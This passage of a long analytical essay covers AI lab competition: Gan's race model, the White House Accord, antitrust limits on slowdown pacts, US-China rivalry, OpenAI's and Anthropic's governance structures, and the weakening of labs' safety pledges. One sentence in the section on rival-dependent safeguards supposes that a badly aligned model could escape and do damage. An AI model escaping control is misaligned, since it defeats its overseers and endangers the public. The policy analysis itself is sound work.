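Gan compares how much safer an extra month must make the labs before they will accept it. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to make up for receiving the money a month later. A racing lab demands about 8.3 points, of which the hazard externality accounts for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. This suggests that the contest is almost entirely to blame, but the two forces strengthen each other, as the results of removing one at a time show:

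| What speeds the labs up | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the hazard externality first reduces it to 33%, and removing the contest then provides only 39% of the total improvement. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the improvement to removing the contest. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reason to speed up.

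The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. These percentages are therefore not measurements of how much competition is to blame. The more robust finding is that labs go much faster with both forces than with either alone.

The common rule is also drastic, because labs would devote almost nothing to capability research at first. They would still make progress because the model assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so after five years 0.06% of a lab's compute would be more than half of all the compute it had at the start. But investors pay for new compute largely because they expect better models. Gan leaves out revenue from customers, so the model can't show whether funding would continue during such a long slowdown. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff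 period by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

Gan also considers what happens if one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% while the others remain free to choose. The others slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement from binding all three. One company's decision would thus bring the world a large benefit, which gives some support to Sacks. But by Gan's formula, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. A company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly accept those odds for long.

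### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure these controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although the signatories accept that turning its provisions into law may make sense later.

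It doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. It might still make the race safer by getting labs to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% at every lab reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Labs respond by spending 75% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, which offsets part of the benefit. The same safety spending combined with a common rule would reduce the probability to about 4%.

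Gan may underestimate the accord in one way, because labs in Gan's model choose their speed once and can't react to new information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, auditors could make restraint possible by revealing how far each lab had got. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals probably wouldn't learn enough about each other's progress.

### Whether labs can legally agree to slow down

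Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to agree not to build superintelligence and to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way. But antitrust law is meant to police agreements between dominant companies. Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow development could count under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as a deal between competitors to restrict output or hold back innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Under that law, according to Gan, the authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards work. This does not guarantee that labs may jointly limit their speed.

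Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would allow competing labs to discuss such limits. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies doubted the waiver because it might strengthen the largest firms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the whole plan would create a cartel that would benefit Anthropic.

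These critics have reason to be suspicious even if everyone involved is sincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing makes both firms about 16% more valuable than racing. All of that gain comes from avoiding a disaster, but an outside regulator would see two rivals delaying better products and expecting to profit from the delay. Gan suggests treating agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but admits the model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

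In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together without a contract because each can watch the other and respond. But each must expect the other to hold back, and it is hard to see how rivals that have been racing for years would come to expect that without talking. A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal among themselves. It would also bind labs that didn't want to cooperate.

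### Competition with China

The most serious objection to a joint slowdown is that American labs might slow down and Chinese ones might not. Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei shares some of the concern and wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

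ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American labs, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, for example, and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay about the same, because Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limiting American labs' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

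How convincing this is depends on the length of the slowdown. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next is short compared with the present lead, though repeated waits would add up. If Chinese labs kept advancing at their own pace, a one-year slowdown would use up most of the lead, even by the larger estimate. Gan's common rule would delay American labs by more than four years, and it is hard to imagine any US government accepting that unless China slowed down too.

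Foreign competition also undermines another of Gan's remedies, which is for every lab to immediately publish everything it learns about making AI more capable. In Gan's model, no lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese labs could read the findings too, and the model does not account for that.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In their pacing strategy, a leader that slows down has to let the follower develop at full speed until it draws level. If their results do apply, pacing would require the United States to let China catch up, which American leaders have been unwilling to offer. Trump wants to stay ahead, and Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead. A follower has little reason to slow down if the agreement is meant to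 keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the proposal's supporters of fearmongering.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem between countries than between companies, because neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its country's leading labs. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not show either government how capable the other country's unreleased models were.

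## Contracts and company structures meant to limit investors' power

OpenAI and Anthropic both took investors' money while trying to keep investors from deciding how to use very powerful AI. OpenAI capped investors' profits, agreed with Microsoft that part of their contract would apply only until AGI arrived, and left a nonprofit in charge. Anthropic used special shares to give control to a trust and to its founders. OpenAI has since given up the profit cap and the AGI condition, and its nonprofit control failed badly in 2023. Anthropic's arrangements haven't yet faced a comparable test.

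### OpenAI's capped profit

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of the profits. If the profits eventually came to $50 billion, the investor would receive $500 million, which is below the cap. If they came to $300 billion, the investor's 1% would be $3 billion, but the investor would receive only $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

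A cap on investors' returns, like a windfall clause, reduces the reward for winning a race. But OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at a hundredfold, which few investments ever reach, so those investors had nearly as much reason to want fast growth as they would have had without the cap.

The cap still became an obstacle when OpenAI needed much more money. In March 2025 it agreed to raise up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, on terms that could cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, and its investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn.

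The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company in place of its claim to everything above the caps. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. For a rough comparison, assume that investors' caps add up to $100 billion, and ignore staff and later investors:

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
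|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $780 billion |

The Foundation would also get more shares if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, so the $780 billion figure is probably too low. Even so, the nonprofit gave up the most in the scenario the cap was designed for, where AGI makes its owners extremely rich.

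### The clause that would have cut Microsoft off

Microsoft's 2019 deal gave it a licence to OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. The board could then decide what to do with AGI without being obliged to share it with Microsoft.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI that they could apply. Willison (2026) traces their attempts to find one in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This definition depended on profit rather than capability, so a machine that surpassed every scientist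 would not be AGI if it couldn't earn enough. The clause had been meant to limit Microsoft's claims, but under this definition it would take effect only when OpenAI was able to satisfy them.

The companies changed the terms again in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

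Little of this remained six months later. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports its removal.

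The change seems to have been more about cloud computing than safety. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company for its customers, describes a dispute over Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with chips. Microsoft objected but did not sue, and the new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

Dropping the clause removed a financial incentive for OpenAI to declare AGI early and for Microsoft to deny it, which could have distorted their judgement about a dangerous technology. But Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become.

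### How OpenAI's board lost to its own staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026). The directors had no duty to earn money for shareholders, and Microsoft had no vote on the board.

Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept. They also had money at stake, because they owned equity and had expected to sell some of it at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* also describes pressure from venture capitalists. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman then left the board.

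Microsoft had influence over OpenAI without needing a vote. It supplied OpenAI's computing and already had a licence to its models, so if the staff had joined Microsoft too, it could have continued much of the work itself. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it might have been left in charge of a company with no staff.

The employees may not have acted for money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors gave them very little explanation. A board that explained itself better might have kept more of its staff. But dismissing a chief executive purely for safety reasons would have put the same shares at risk, and a board facing a dangerous model may be unable to explain its concerns publicly.

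### What the 2025 restructuring left in place

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would end the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped that part of the plan. Investors still got rid of the profit cap, but the nonprofit kept control, largely because public officials had the power to object.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft received about 27% of it, worth roughly $135 billion at the time. Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware obtained a commitment that, on questions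 of safety and security, the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

This gives the Foundation more formal power than Microsoft, despite its slightly smaller stake. But when the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation seems unlikely to dismiss the company's directors often.

Elon Musk tried to undo much more of OpenAI's transformation in court. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted both men dismissed and the for-profit company dismantled, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

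On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before jurors could consider whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him, so the verdict does not settle either question. Musk owned a competing lab and would have gained commercially if the court had broken up OpenAI.

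### Anthropic's public benefit status

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference this can make. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would run the company badly, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interests too.

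However, directors have wide discretion in weighing those interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for striking the wrong balance, and in a listed company the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. A person harmed by a model could sue Anthropic for other reasons, but couldn't use this rule to make it put safety first. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors it may not achieve its stated purpose.

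### The trust that chooses most of the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give people with no financial interest in Anthropic some power over the company. The trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. It holds the company's only Class T share, which can't earn it any money but lets it elect a majority of the board.

The trust has no say in daily management and can't dismiss the chief executive. The directors it elects could do so if they outvoted the others, but they may struggle to get a majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders choose another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must approve the appointment, and the founders will probably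 control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual independence rules. If the founders do control the committee, the trust can't get the fourth director it needs for a majority without their consent.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. One of the directors it chose resigned in May 2026, and it had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For several months, then, the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only three of the six directors. Shareholders had chosen the other three, and under the rules at the time Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

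The trustees' expertise has changed too. In late 2023 they included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

He also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and guessed that it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic now has Class E shares, which let employees other than the founders vote on limited matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust.

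### The founders' single share

The seven founders control most other votes through the single Class F share, which is held by Founder LLC, a company in which each founder has one vote. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues, and gives no right to profits. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, a majority of the founders normally decides how to vote the share, though some decisions need a larger majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that four founders can therefore control the company's ordinary votes.

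The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which will give each founder 1.6% of the vote after the listing, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This brings the seven founders' combined vote to about 61%, though they own only about an eighth of the existing shares.

The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Even if every other Class A shareholder voted the same way, they couldn't outvote the founders' 50.1%. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would give ordinary shareholders real influence over the result.

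Amazon and Google have less formal power in Anthropic than someone who buys a single share on the stock exchange. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that such business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as Class A shares but almost no votes. Class N shares become Class A shares only if the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

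The Class F share won't last forever. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders then get the founders' powers, but not the trust's:

| Decision | While the founders hold the Class F share | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General shareholder votes | Usually any four founders | Class A shareholders |
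| The minority of directors that the trust doesn't choose | Usually any four founders | Class A shareholders |
| The majority of directors | The trust, apparently needing a committee's consent for one | The trust |

The Standard adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. A hostile investor could not replace the board in one vote, and could not win a majority while the trust kept its share. If anyone else came to hold the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but they would decide how to interpret it.

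### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's founders are unusual mainly because they share power with each other and with a trust. Founders who can't be outvoted are common in technology. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of all companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class of shares returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks in their first three years.

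Google, DeepMind and xAI have no outside body like Anthropic's trust. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it was not legally binding. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's leaders later spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024.

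The independent board committees that Google, Meta and xAI promised to set up under the White House Accord won't have the power to replace a founder.

Founders with strong control can ignore good advice as well as bad. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted shareholders who wanted it to do more about children's safety, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Those investors wanted more caution than management did, and the founder's votes protected the company from them.

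### Would Anthropic's structure hold?

After Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether a similar crisis could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't. Unlike the OpenAI directors who fired Altman, Anthropic's directors have ordinary duties to shareholders as well as a public purpose, so investors have less reason to fear that the board will disregard them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. Asked about the possibility in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she said, "Yes, I think we could."

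Hadfield's answer looks better today because Anthropic's staff have much more to lose than OpenAI's did. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the shares covered by employees' options and unvested awards were worth about $275 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over safety and the shares collapsed, employees would have a strong financial reason to demand his return. Amazon and Google couldn't vote against the board, but Anthropic depends on them for computing and sales, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing in 2023.

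The structure seems more likely to work when the founders themselves want to be careful. If they delayed a model and the share price fell, public shareholders couldn't elect a different board. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces what they would personally lose. They still have reason to care about the price, because a founder's remaining fifth would be worth more than $4 billion at the first day's close, and a higher price would mean more money for the causes they support.

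Some critics worry instead that a board devoted to a mission might resist investors too effectively. Fortune compares OpenAI's old board with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent directors angered investors in its parent company, Unilever. Seven US states sold nearly $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. One critic complained that the directors could do whatever they wanted and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. An AI lab's investors might fairly say the same about a trust whose members choose their own successors, but a trust that investors could easily overrule would offer no protection from them.

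Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Amodei believes Anthropic has already passed some such tests. In his reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei cites the company's refusal to sell to businesses based in China, its clash with the US Department of War and its delay of a powerful model called Mythos. Calvin points to Anthropic's enormous computing deals and its decision to abandon its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

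Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them. The decisions are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for their principles. They provide much less evidence about the trust, because neither man's list includes a case in which it stopped the founders from doing something they wanted.

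## What competition has done to safety work

Competition can weaken or strengthen safety work. A lab in a hurry may test less or go back on a promise that would slow it down, but a lab may also spend more on preventing accidents if its customers dislike them. Labs have done both since 2023, and competition explains some of these changes much better than others.

### Testing times, safety reports and OpenAI's 20%

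Before releasing a model, a lab has its own staff and outside specialists test whether it can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only a few days for this. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. People who knew about the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

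Both explanations are probably right. Automated tests are faster, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less new work. But a lab can automate only the tests it has thought of. People usually find unexpected dangers by spending time with a model, and a few days leaves little time for that.

Labs also publish a safety report with most major models, describing the tests and their results. In 2025 several of these reports came late or not at all. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the March version was experimental. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August. Competition is harder to blame for these delays, because a lab that has finished its tests loses little time by writing them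 up. Either the tests weren't finished, which would be worrying, or nobody treated the report as urgent.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Both team leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

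OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety work was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute the company had in 2023. If a lab with 100 chips promises 20 of them to safety and later grows to 300 chips, the promised share falls from 20% to less than 7%. Competition probably made even this amount hard to give up, since OpenAI could use the chips to serve ChatGPT's users or train its next model. But OpenAI had also set no timetable for handing over the compute, and internal politics may have mattered too, since one of the safety team's leaders had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

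### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found little evidence of how well such voluntary measures work. This is partly because labs mostly check their own compliance, and partly because nobody can count the accidents a framework prevented.

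Some frameworks let a lab relax its safeguards if its rivals have weaker ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind had also written that whether it adopted some safeguards might depend on whether other labs did.

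Such clauses have a sensible argument behind them when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give the same help protects few people. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a lab's badly aligned model could escape and do damage however many other badly aligned models there are. The clauses can also lead one lab to relax its rules because a second has, and a third to relax its own because of the first.

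### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would stop training more capable models or delay their release. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

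*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception to the promise through successive versions of the policy. At first, the exception applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

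On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

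Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, gave further reasons for it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause and badly damaged the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

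The higher thresholds also seemed to require security that could keep out a major government's hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach these thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security ready by then without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone else to act. The original idea was that tests would show clearly when AI had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab that paused amid such doubt might seem to be raising a false alarm.

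Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing protections, and promised to publish a list of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also made some promises that depend on its competitors. Most of these concern "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers:

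| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
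| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes what worries people most about a race. The leader promises to be careful only while it stays ahead, as in Armstrong's model.

Several critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was binding, but said he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. A third reader pointed out that both Karnofsky and Amodei stood to become very rich when Anthropic went public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner against building superhuman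 AI, had never believed in the policy and asked people to remember that he had been "right to call it empty", according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also liked the new reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But a company faces a scandal if it releases a dangerous model after promising to pause, and probably doesn't if it publishes a report admitting the danger and explaining why it went ahead. Williams and Freund add that if no lab can be careful on its own, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They said this in March, six months before Amodei publicly called for pacing.

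Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the timing with threats from the US Department of Defense, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic. This explanation is weaker because the dispute was about military uses of Claude, not about when to stop training, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

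This change is the easiest of those described here to trace to competition, because Anthropic said so itself. A lab without rivals would have faced the same difficulties with security and uncertain tests, but could have waited for someone to solve them. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the company added a sentence in April making clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It had always been free to pause, but the old policy was meant to oblige it to do so even when it might not want to.

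### How nine companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest broad comparison of the labs' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including safety benchmark results, whistleblower protections and the quality of each safety framework. It also sent the nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

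| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in late 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F |
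| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02 points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the panel also leaned towards people already worried about advanced AI. Mistral, which lets customers download and modify its models, objected that the index penalises this approach. It argued that outsiders can examine an open model, whereas with closed models a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

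The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some mentioned competitors when they did so. Four rivals moving in the same direction is reasonable evidence of a shared pressure. The institute's safety grades are poor evidence about competition, however, because the three companies with the highest grades are among the fiercest competitors, while xAI faces much the same rivals and got an F. Management, staff and resources must explain a good deal of the difference.

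### What 272 experts think of competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts expected a severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the joint highest score, with dangerous AI capabilities. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). In a scenario with practical safety measures, competition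 was no longer among the five risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the experts seem to think the problem is partly fixable.

Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of belief, not as forecasts with a proven record. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Anthropic's shares lost more than $100 billion in value between the opening and the close of their first day of trading, though the experts presumably had more serious damage in mind. The definition of the risk also assumed that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts judged how bad the results might be, not whether the effect exists.

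The experts thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with these risks, but that users and the general public were the most exposed to them.

### When competition makes products safer

Most businesses that buy AI want it to be reliable. A travel agency whose chatbot gives people wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking may have to compensate them and may lose them as customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of how much companies will spend to prevent such mistakes.

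In the model, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, which build their own products on it. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, including the cost of accidents, is

c = a + b/nᵝ

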